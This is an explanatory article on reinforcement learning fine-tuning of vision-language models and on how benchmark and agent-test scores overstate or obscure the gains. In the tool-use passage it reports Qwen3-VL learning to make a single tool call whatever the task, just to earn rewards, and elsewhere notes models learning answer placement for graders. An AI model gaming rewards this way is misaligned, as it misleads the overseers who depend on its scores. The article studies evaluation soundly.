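# Measuring and forecasting capability gains from reinforcement learning fine-tuning of multimodal language models

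## How reinforcement learning fine-tuning works and what counts as a gain

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An older form trains models to give answers that people prefer. The form discussed here mostly uses tasks with answers that software can check, such as mathematics problems with known results. Developers first applied this form to text problems. Since 2025 they have also applied it widely to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images, and often video, as input alongside text.

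Developers usually report the results of this stage as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed way of marking them. A score can rise because the model reasons better or picks more out of the image. It can also rise because the model writes longer answers, or has learned to put its answer in the place the marking program checks. RL is also only one of the things that change between commercial releases. Measuring these gains or forecasting future ones requires knowing what happens in training and exactly what was compared to produce a reported gain.

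### The parts and training stages of a vision-language model

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, one set for each small patch. A much smaller network, called a merger, projector, adapter or connector, converts the features into visual tokens, the same kind of unit in which the language model receives text. The language model then processes both kinds of token together and writes its answer one token at a time. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical case, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Its merger combines each 2 × 2 block of features into a single token, and the largest version of the model has 235 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and uses 22 billion of them for each token.

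The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual order of training. Developers pretrain a vision encoder or take an existing one. They align the connector with a language model that has already had its own pretraining on text, then train all the parts on example answers, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). RL comes last, and ZAYA1-VL-8B itself went out without it. Qwen3-VL went through a longer version of the same sequence:

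| Stage of Qwen3-VL's training | What happens | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Only the merger learns | 67 billion tokens |
| Multimodal pretraining | All parts learn, on images and text | about 1 trillion tokens |
| Long-context pretraining | The same, with longer inputs | about 1 trillion tokens |
| Ultra-long-context adaptation | The same, with inputs up to 262,144 tokens | 100 billion tokens |
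| SFT | The model imitates example answers | about 1.2 million samples |
| Distillation | Smaller models learn to match a stronger one | text only |
| RL on reasoning tasks | The model learns from its own scored attempts | about 30,000 prompts |

Other developers depart from this order. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team varied the share and timing of visual tokens within a fixed budget of image and text tokens. Including 10% visual tokens from the start gave a score of 43.8 on visual reasoning, compared with 39.0 when a 50% share was added late. The team then did SFT on text alone and used RL to make the model rely on images properly. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a design that instead freezes both the encoder and the language model and trains only a projector of about 50 million parameters, first by SFT and then by RL, so any gain from RL must come from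 changes to the projector.

RL needs much less data than the other training stages. *LoopVL* (2026) used 16.81 billion tokens for SFT and 6 million for visual RL. However, the RL figure appears to count only the dataset. A model generates most of its own training text during RL, so such counts understate how much training RL involves.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The previous standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically of similar size, alongside the model to estimate an attempt's expected score. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of several attempts at the same problem as the baseline.

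*Reinforced MLLM* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of RL for multimodal models, includes a geometry problem with a picture of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 3 and 4. The task is to find the lateral area of the cone formed by rotating the triangle about the side of length 4. The answer is 15π. Suppose a VLM makes four complete attempts, or rollouts. Rollouts 1 and 4 get 15π. Rollout 2 uses the cone's height instead of its slant height and gets 12π. Rollout 3 misreads the figure, swaps the two sides and gets 20π. A program compares each final answer with 15π and returns the scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. A score from an automatic check like this is called a verifiable reward.

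The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout, which is its score relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the number of rollouts. The mean of 1, 0, 0, 1 is 0.5. Every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Rollouts 1 and 4 get (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and rollouts 2 and 3 get (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by G − 1, gives about ±0.87.)

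Finally, the update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts 1 and 4 and lowers the probability of those in rollouts 2 and 3. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the update treats the misread figure and the geometry error the same way. If a rollout misread the figure but still reached 15π, the update would reinforce the misreading too.

With scores of 1, 0, 0, 0, the lone success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four rollouts succeed, or all fail, no score differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This is one reason developers filter their prompts. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes discarding multimodal prompts on which all 16 sampled responses failed, and then, for each model, those it already solved more than 90% of the time. *The Art of Scaling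 Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all, and found that the three performed about equally well on text-only mathematics.

The algorithm also limits how far one batch can move the model. For each token it takes the ratio ρ of the token's new probability to its old one and maximizes

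$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1, this quantity grows until ρ reaches 1.2 and then stays flat, so there is no further gain from raising that token's probability. The original GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Khatri and colleagues left that penalty out, as several large training efforts had.

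Training repeats this step thousands of times. DeepSeek's researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a text-only model, for 10,400 steps. In each step they sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts.

Image tasks need different checks, but the step is the same. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document-reading model trained by sending each rollout to a task-specific reward function, which returns a score between 0 and 1. For open-ended questions, the Qwen team has a second model judge the response against a reference answer, which is more flexible than a fixed rule but presumably easier to exploit.

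Reinforcement learning fine-tuning depends on the model sometimes succeeding. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) showed this with a toy text task that rewarded a model only for producing one particular film quotation. A model that produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time before training made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned the task. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Giving partial credit for near misses could teach even behaviour that the starting model almost never showed.

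### From o1 to models that use computers

OpenAI presented o1, the first widely known model of this kind, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more RL and with more time to think before answering, but left out the training recipe. DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero from a pretrained text model without SFT, rewarding only correct final answers and the required format. R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-R1 itself was trained with SFT on a small set of example solutions, then RL, another round of SFT, and more RL.

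Researchers extended the method to images within weeks. A timeline by Zhou and colleagues lists dozens of multimodal methods by April 2025, for tasks including object recognition, video and graphical interfaces. Most of these models still reasoned only in text, even about images. Larger projects soon trained many skills together. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reported that RL in one domain improved results in others, and that joint training helped more. *Youtu-VL* (2026) described training in three successive rounds, for perception, reasoning and general tasks.

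Agents that operate a computer arrived at almost the same time as R1. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) combined the vision of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, with reasoning trained by RL. It took screenshots as input and acted through a virtual mouse and keyboard. In January 2025 it completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that tests agents on a full operating system. The previous best was 22.0%, and people completed 72.4%.

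Rewards are harder to design for models that take actions, such as calling tools. When the Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL to use tools on images, early versions ended up making only one tool call, whatever the task required, because one call was enough to earn two of the rewards. The team had to add another reward for making a suitable number of calls. A rising training reward is therefore weak evidence of a gain without a separate test.

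### The quantities behind a reported score

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Results vary between attempts, so evaluators usually estimate it by averaging several rollouts per problem. Pass@k is the share solved at least once in k attempts, and it measures the range of problems the model can solve at all.

A held-out test consists of problems the model did not train on. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 randomly chosen prompts from their mathematics dataset and, every 100 training steps, averaged the model's success over 16 rollouts per prompt. A gain on these prompts shows that the model learned more than the particular questions it practised on. The researchers also tested on AIME 2024, where a gain shows that the skill carries over to problems from another source, which is closer to what most people want to know.

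RL compute is the computation used in the RL stage, which developers state in GPU-hours, arithmetic operations or training steps. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to its successor o3. GPU-hours are comparable only between runs on the same chip. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues also took 100,000 GPU-hours, but on a newer generation of Nvidia hardware than DeepSeek's. Forecasters usually predict the rest of a run from curves of score against RL compute.

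Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer, and it depends mostly on how many tokens the model writes. Changing it can change a score without any training. On AIME 2024, OpenAI reported 74% for o1 with one answer per problem, 83% with the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 answers.

An agent also has a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. In OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, the scaffold adds a screenshot to the model's input, the model reasons about what to do next, and the scaffold carries out the click or keystroke. This cycle repeats until the task ends. OpenAI found that the success rate on OSWorld rose when it allowed the agent more steps. A score on such a test therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the step limit.

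### Gains within a model and gains between releases

People often confuse two kinds of gain. A within-model gain is how much RL improved the starting checkpoint, the saved model from which the run began. A between-release gain is how much better one released model is than an earlier one, whatever the reason.

Two reported gains on AIME 2024 are nearly the same size but come from different kinds of comparison. R1-Zero gained 62 percentage points in pass@1 over its training run, and o1 scored 65 points higher than GPT-4o (74.4% versus 9.3%, although the text of OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-4o 12%). DeepSeek measured one model before and after one RL run, so only RL had changed its parameters. OpenAI compared two products. It credits RL for the improvement, and its plot of accuracy against training compute makes that believable. But it did not say which checkpoint o1 started from or how the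 rest of its training differed from GPT-4o's, and it ran o1 at the highest inference setting.

R1-Zero's 62-point gain includes the effect of extra inference compute. Its answers grew longer throughout training, and when the researchers doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, at about step 8,200, both answer length and accuracy jumped. Some of the gain may also come from learning how to present an answer, since the starting checkpoint had no SFT and the reward covered format as well as correctness. A run that starts after SFT has less of this to learn.

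On images, o1 beat GPT-4o by 9 points on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, and by 10 on MathVista, which tests mathematics in visual contexts. Both are between-release gains, and GPT-4o had already scored above 60% on each, which left far less room for improvement than on AIME. Developers also report within-model results for VLMs, but they tend to do so selectively. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* reports gains from RL of "up to" 10.6%, which is the best case and not a good guide to the typical one. *Kimi K2.5* shows accuracy rising with RL compute on four visual benchmarks. It also reports that RL on visual tasks raised scores on three text benchmarks by about two points each, for example from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. The table properly compares scores before and after RL, but it has no control run with the same amount of RL on text alone,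 which would be needed to credit the images in particular.

To establish a within-model gain, an evaluator has to run both the starting checkpoint and the finished model on the same held-out problems, with the same prompts, token limit and (for agents) scaffold. To show that RL did better than another kind of further training, the evaluator also needs a control run, such as one that uses the same compute for more SFT.

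A between-release gain is easier to establish, because the evaluator only needs to test the two released models under the same conditions, but explaining it is much harder. The Qwen team reports that its 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL surpassed the previous generation's 72-billion-parameter model on reasoning tasks. Between the two generations, the team changed the position encoding, the connections from the vision encoder into the language model, the handling of time in video, the weighting of text against images, and most of the training data. It also put more compute into the stages after pretraining, including RL. Measuring RL's share of the gain would require scores from checkpoints saved just before and after the RL stage, or training runs that each leave out one change. Comparing the released "thinking" and "non-thinking" versions would not isolate the effect of RL, because their SFT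 data also differs.

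## Choosing benchmarks that test visual reasoning

A higher benchmark score after RL is good evidence of better visual reasoning only if the questions require the image, guessing earns few points, the answer key is correct, and the model had room to improve. Many popular benchmarks don't meet these conditions. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) audited 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks and found that at least 68.8% were flawed because models could answer them without the image, nearly every current model already answered them correctly, or the question or its marking was defective. Tests of agents need additional checks.

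### The blind test

The simplest way to find out whether a benchmark needs its images is to give the model the same questions and answer options without the images, then score its answers as usual.

Suppose a model scores 70% with images and 45% without them on four-option questions, where random guessing gets 25%. Dividing 45 by 70 suggests that the model keeps 64% of its score without seeing anything, but this counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the chance score $c$ from both numbers first:

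$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c} = \frac{45 - 25}{70 - 25} \approx 0.44$$

The model keeps 44% of its above-chance score without the images, and the other 56% (25 of 45 points) depends on them. Suppose the model guesses at random on every question it can't answer. It can then answer 60% of the questions with the images and about 27% without them, so the images let it answer another third of the questions.

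The correction can change which benchmarks appear to depend on images. Ye and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on BLINK, a set of perception tasks, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, which has mathematics problems with diagrams. The uncorrected ratios were almost the same, at 0.83 for BLINK and 0.85 for MathVerse. After correction they were 0.27 and 0.66, so BLINK depends on its images far more than MathVerse does.

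The same subtraction works on gains. If RL raises the example model's score from 70% to 76% with images and from 45% to 50% without them, then five of the six points gained don't require images, and the part of the score that depends on images has grown by one point. This is a cautious estimate, because a model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one.

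The result depends on how the evaluator runs the test, including which chance score they use. Dividing 100% by the number of options gives a chance score that is too low if some answers are more common than others, so the score for always giving the most common answer is a safer baseline. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes models that, without images, gave the same answer to every question in a task and still scored well because that answer was often right.

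Refusals also affect scores when images are removed. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-5-nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of questions without images, compared with 10.3% with them. Marking all of those as wrong makes a benchmark seem to depend more on images than it does. The wording of the prompt has a similar effect. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 without images using two prompts, one that didn't mention the missing image and one that did and told the model to guess. GPT-5.1 mostly did better with the first prompt, which makes it the stricter test of whether a benchmark requires images.

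A model can also learn to do well on a benchmark without visual input. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes training a text-only model on part of a benchmark's questions and testing it on the rest. This raised the blind score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, but did little on MMMU. This test is probably more informative than the ordinary blind test for measuring RL gains, because RL on similar questions could teach the same patterns.

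### How MMMU became MMMU-Pro

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) collected 11,500 college-level problems in 30 subjects, with pictures such as charts, maps and chemical structures. Most were multiple-choice questions with four options. Researchers soon found that language models without vision could answer many of them. One question asked for the five stages of a virus infection labelled in a figure, and a text-only model picked the right option by relying on the usual order of the stages.

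Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the MMMU test as *MMMU-Pro* in three steps. First, they gave the questions to four text-only models, ten times each, and dropped any question that at least three of the models usually got right. They then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions and had experts, helped by GPT-4o, raise the number of options from four to as many as ten. The experts also removed 70 questions that were poorly linked to their images, which left 1,730. Finally, annotators took a photo or screenshot of each question displayed on a screen, to make a second version of the test in which the model receives only an image containing the question.

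| Score (%) | MMMU | MMMU-Pro, 4 options | MMMU-Pro, 10 options | MMMU-Pro, question inside image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 14.1 |

The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the last two columns. Models' scores fell by between 16.8 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 26.9 points (VILA-1.5-40B) on that measure. VILA-1.5-40B scored close to chance when it had to read the question from the image.

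Some of the fall comes from fewer lucky guesses. If GPT-4o either knew an answer or guessed, its 64.7% with four options means it knew about 53% of the answers, and it would score about 59% with ten options. It actually scored 54.0%, so lost lucky guesses explain roughly half of the 10.7-point drop. The rest presumably came from wrong options that were harder to rule out.

Models have since regained the lost accuracy. In work published in March 2026, Asadi and colleagues tested three newer models on the four-option version, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4o's 64.7%. The table's last two columns are calculated from their counts of correct answers, with chance at 25%.

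| Model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Uncorrected ratio | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Developers have released stronger models since, so the best scores in late 2026 are presumably higher. Yue and colleagues estimated that the strongest human experts would get 88.6% on the four-option version, which leaves little room for scores to rise further.

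The scores without images are almost twice the chance level, although a filter was meant to remove questions that could be answered from text alone. The filter used text-only models from 2024, and newer models have more knowledge. The questions may also be in the newer models' training data, since public tests tend to leak into it. Still, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor with images and 5 points lower without them. That looks like a real visual gain, unless the newer model declined to answer more often when it had no images.

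Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of the 1,730. This filter makes MMMU-Pro look worse than it is, because if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on about 58% of questions. Repeating the blind test several times for each question, as Yue and colleagues did, is a better filter.

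### Withholding, degrading and swapping images

Blind scores are high on other benchmarks too. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their scores without images. These ratios are not corrected for chance, and one of the six, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions. A model that scored 70% on such a test with images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its score. Yuan and colleagues had five smaller current models answer each question eight times without its image, and average accuracy was 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams. *DatBench* (2026) reports that, in a pool tested on 27 models, over 70% of the questions in its "general" category were answerable without the image.

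Averages hide large differences between tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* tests Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash on 13 tasks. Removing the images barely changed scores on three tasks and lowered them by up to 60 points on others. On one extra multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without the image.

Careful selection helps. MMStar is a set of 1,500 four-option questions chosen because they seemed to need the image. Degtiarev and colleagues ran three small models on it with and without images, and on 20.2% of the questions the models did exactly as well either way. When they randomly shuffled the no-image results among the questions, 17.0% still matched, so the overlap was only about 3 percentage points above chance. On more than half of the matching questions, every model was wrong both times, so those matches don't suggest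 that the text gives the answer away.

A benchmark can pass the blind test and still require little visual information. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Without any image, all seven fell to about chance. When the researchers discarded 75% of the visual tokens, however, the accuracy of two models fell by only about 3%, and that of two others did not decline steadily. They also edited pictures to replace the object in question with something unrelated, so that the right answer was always "no". Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" 35% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, did so 63% of the time. The rest of the scene was apparently enough to suggest the object. A gain on POPE could therefore come from better use of context, with no improvement in spotting objects.

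Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, swapped the whole image while the model was reasoning. They built 800 pairs of similar images for which the same question had different answers. After a model had reasoned about one image, they added a line such as "Wait, let me check the image again" and swapped in the other image before the model continued. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8% when it saw the second image from the start, but only 34.1% after a swap. Its score recovered to 85.4% when it was asked in a user message to look again, so it could see the change.

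The 32-billion-parameter "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL lost 48.3 points in this test, and the ordinary version lost 17.9. The two versions differ in more than RL, and the test is artificial, since pictures do not normally change halfway through an answer. Still, the test shows that a model's remark about checking the figure is poor evidence that it used the figure.

### Gains that need no training images

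A gain may have little to do with visual training even if it disappears when the evaluator removes the images. Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by RL on geometry problems, using the real diagrams in some runs and replacing each with a plain grey picture in others. They then tested every model with real diagrams. Training on real diagrams raised accuracy by 23.8 points from a base of 17.5%, and training on grey pictures raised it by 12.5 points, about half as much. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training on grey pictures produced 78% of the gain from training on real diagrams.

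No version gained more than 5 points when tested without images. The models had learned something from text, perhaps how to work through geometry problems, that helped only when a diagram supplied the numbers. An evaluator who ran only the ordinary blind test would have wrongly concluded that the improvement was visual.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, found the same effect with black images, on physics as well as mathematics. They traced it to the wording of the training questions. With a quarter of the training text deleted, blind training still raised a 4-billion-parameter model's MathVerse score by up to 26.6 points, but with all of the text deleted the gain was almost zero. Mistral, a commercial developer, reports in *Magistral* (2025) that RL on text alone raised its reasoning models' scores by 5 points on MMMU and by 12 on the version of MMMU-Pro with questions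 inside images. So scores can rise substantially after training without images even on that version, which looks like the most visual of these benchmarks.

Ye and colleagues also built a test that is much harder to pass without using the image. Each question comes with two nearly identical plots that have different answers. For example, one question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, which is −1 in the first plot and 6 in the second. A model earns credit only if it gets both right, so a model that ignores the image scores zero because it gives the same answer twice. RL on plots of this kind raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on related 20-point plots from 42.5% to 74.0% in 30 steps. Training with grey pictures for the same number of steps added almost nothing, so the gain clearly came from the images, although the skill is narrow.

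### What the main tests measure

Developers often list several visual benchmarks side by side as if they measured one ability. They differ a good deal:

| Test | Questions | What they mostly require |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Mathematics with function plots, statistical charts and other pictures | Reading values from the image and calculating with them |
| MathVision | Competition problems from 16 branches of mathematics, including topology and graph theory | Difficult mathematical reasoning |
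| CharXiv | Charts from scientific papers | Reading chart elements and combining them |
| MMMU-Pro | College-level problems in 30 subjects | Subject knowledge and, in one version, reading the question from the image |
| BLINK | Short perception tasks, such as judging which of two points is nearer | Perception, with little calculation |
| SeePhys Pro | The same physics problems in four forms, from pure text to a single image | Solving a problem equally well when the information is in the picture |

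These descriptions are only a rough guide to what limits a particular model. For example, *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that better visual information would correct more errors than better reasoning would on MathVista, while the reverse was generally true on MMMU.

SeePhys Pro is the most useful of the newer tests for separating the two, because it changes how a problem is presented while keeping the physics the same. Annotators rewrote each of 1,000 problems in four ways. The first version is all text. The second moves the layout, such as a circuit's wiring, into a diagram. The third also moves the values and labels into the diagram, and the fourth puts everything, including a handwritten statement of the problem, into one image. The average score of 15 models fell from 49.2% on the first version to 35.8% on the last. The largest drop, 7.4 points, came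 when the values and labels moved into the diagram, so the difficulty lies largely in reading quantities and matching them to the right objects.

GPT-5.4 fell from 67.4% to 53.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 74.0% to 46.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only 4.5 points, to 66.5%. The Claude and Gemini figures come from a subset of 200 problems. A group of 100 Chinese high-school students scored between 54% and 60% on all four versions.

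After ordinary RL on physics problems, a small Qwen model scored higher on all four versions, but the gap between its text and image scores grew from 3.5 to 7.5 points. Xiang and colleagues take this as a sign that RL did not improve the model's use of images. The gap grew partly because the model scored only 9.9% on the text version before training, so it could not lose many points on the image version. As a share of the text score, the image score fell slightly, from 65% to 59%, which still gives no sign that training made the model better at using images.

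### Wrong answer keys and saturation

When a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model loses points for answering correctly. The usual way to find such errors is to look for questions on which capable models agree with one another but disagree with the key. On MMStar, Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 questions (8.9%) where every readable answer was the same "wrong" option. The share was highest, at 14.4%, in fine-grained perception, where gains from better vision should appear. The key may still be right on these questions, because models often make the same mistakes. When two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, so someone still has to check each question.

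Yuan and colleagues did have people check. Twelve models all failed on 695 questions, and reviewers found that 27.8% of these had defects such as a wrong key, an ambiguous question or unreliable marking. The other questions were presumably just hard. The whole audit removed questions in stages:

| Stage | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Original pool | | 23,250 |
| Answerable from text | 9,465 | 13,785 |
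| Over 90% average accuracy across 12 models | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Defective | 1,569 | 7,262 |

Of the questions that survived the first two filters, 18% were defective. This is a general problem with making tests harder. Models fail on defective questions, so a filter that keeps the questions models get wrong also keeps the defective ones.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so alike that it no longer separates them. The most systematic study is by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who examined 60 benchmarks, all of them text-only. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, $s_1 - s_5$, and divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap:

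$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

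The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For example, if the best model scores 80% on a 1,600-question test and the fifth-best scores 75%, the test is treated as having 40 questions and gets an index of 0.75, which counts as highly saturated. With all 1,600 questions counted, the index is practically zero because the five-point gap is well beyond chance. The order of the benchmarks changed little when the researchers varied this setting, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category when they used the full number of questions. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one is saturated.

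Scores can also level off well below 100%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the same index to several kinds of text task and found that some question sets containing ambiguous items were highly saturated even though the best scores were far from perfect. A benchmark's remaining room for improvement is the gap between current scores and the best achievable score, which ambiguous questions and incorrect answer keys lower.

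A before-and-after comparison needs a benchmark on which the model being trained has room to improve. A benchmark that no longer separates the leading models can still work for a 7-billion-parameter model that starts at 40%. If the test is so hard that the starting checkpoint scores almost nothing, real progress may not show in the scores.

Cleaning a benchmark matters more for measuring gains than for ranking models. Yuan and colleagues tested 27 models, which ranked in almost the same order on the cleaned set as on the original pool (rank correlation 0.98) but scored 20.3% lower on average. The cleaning kept only 15.7% of MMMU's questions but 96.0% of those in ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 66.8% across the seven abilities the cleaned set covers. It did best on diagrams and text in images (82.3%) and worst on visual logic (40.4%),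 where there is the most room to measure a gain.

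## Measuring gains on tasks that agents carry out

An agent benchmark gives a model a job, such as fixing a bug or editing a spreadsheet, and scores the finished work. The model takes many actions to do the job, using software that the evaluator supplies. The score can therefore change by many points while the model's parameters stay the same, so an evaluator measuring the gain from RL has to keep many more conditions constant than in a question-answering test.

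### The parts of an agent benchmark

An agent benchmark consists of an environment in which the agent acts, a set of tasks, a scaffold, a budget (of steps, tokens, time or money) and a grader that decides whether the agent succeeded. Three widely cited benchmarks differ in almost all of these:

| Part | OSWorld | SWE-bench Verified | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Linux computer with internet access | Copy of an open-source Python project | Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications |
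| Tasks | 361 short computer chores | 500 reported software issues | 240 freelance projects |
| Scaffold | Shows the screen, carries out mouse and keyboard commands | Chosen by each evaluator | Coding agent with added screen control and a critic |
| Budget | Often 100 steps | Chosen by each evaluator | 24 hours and $50 or $150 per project |
| Grader | Script that checks the final state of the computer | Hidden software tests | People who compare the work with a professional's |

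A scaffold can raise a score by giving the agent an easier way to do the task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that models that can run code score considerably higher on OSWorld's official leaderboard than models that only use the screen. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, lists each entry's step limit and whether the agent could run code, make several attempts or read a text description of the screen. Two scores are comparable only if all of these settings match.

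The scaffold can include a second model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes text-only tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with an option that had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer any question Fable 5 refused. With this option on, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

Evaluators disagree about which scaffold to use. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes running every model on a coding benchmark in the same plain scaffold, which offers only a command line. For the Remote Labor Index, the organisation runs each model in the strongest commercial scaffold for its family. Using the same scaffold is better for comparing models, while using the strongest one is better for finding out what people could do with them today.

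Even when the starting checkpoint and the finished model run in the same scaffold, part of the gain may come from familiarity with the tools, because the developer has usually trained only the finished model in that scaffold. Running both in a second scaffold that was not used in training would show how large that part is.

An agent's budget also affects its score, although a larger budget does not always help. Franzen (2026) reports results on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software change is good enough to merge into a real project, in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its High effort setting and $44.70 at Max, where it scored lower than at the cheaper Xhigh setting. Fable 5.2 beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 49.1% to 41.1%, but Fable ran at Xhigh and Carbon at Medium, so some of the lead may come from the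 difference in effort.

A score is more informative when reported with the resources used to reach it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra time does not explain that gain. Ideally, an evaluator would run the starting checkpoint and the finished model under several resource limits, because RL often teaches a model to work longer, and a single step limit may cut off one of them more often than the other.

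The grader's rule for partial success also affects how large a gain looks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that the benchmark checks many points in each task and reports two scores, the share of tasks on which every check passes and the average share of checks passed. Suppose a task has ten checks and an agent passes each with 90% probability, independently of the others. Its partial score is 90%, but it completes only about 35% of tasks. If training raises the probability to 95%, the partial score rises by 5 percentage points and the full score by about 25. Both scores are correct, but someone who saw only the full score might think the agent had learned much more.

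### OSWorld and the tasks that don't need the screen

Each OSWorld task gives the agent an instruction and a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The agent might have to duplicate two slides or fill the background of a picture with green. When the agent stops, a script checks whether the computer is in the required state, however the agent got there. The benchmark's page, *OSWorld*, lists 369 tasks, but evaluators usually leave out eight that need Google Drive. The best model completed 12.24% of the tasks when the benchmark came out in 2024.

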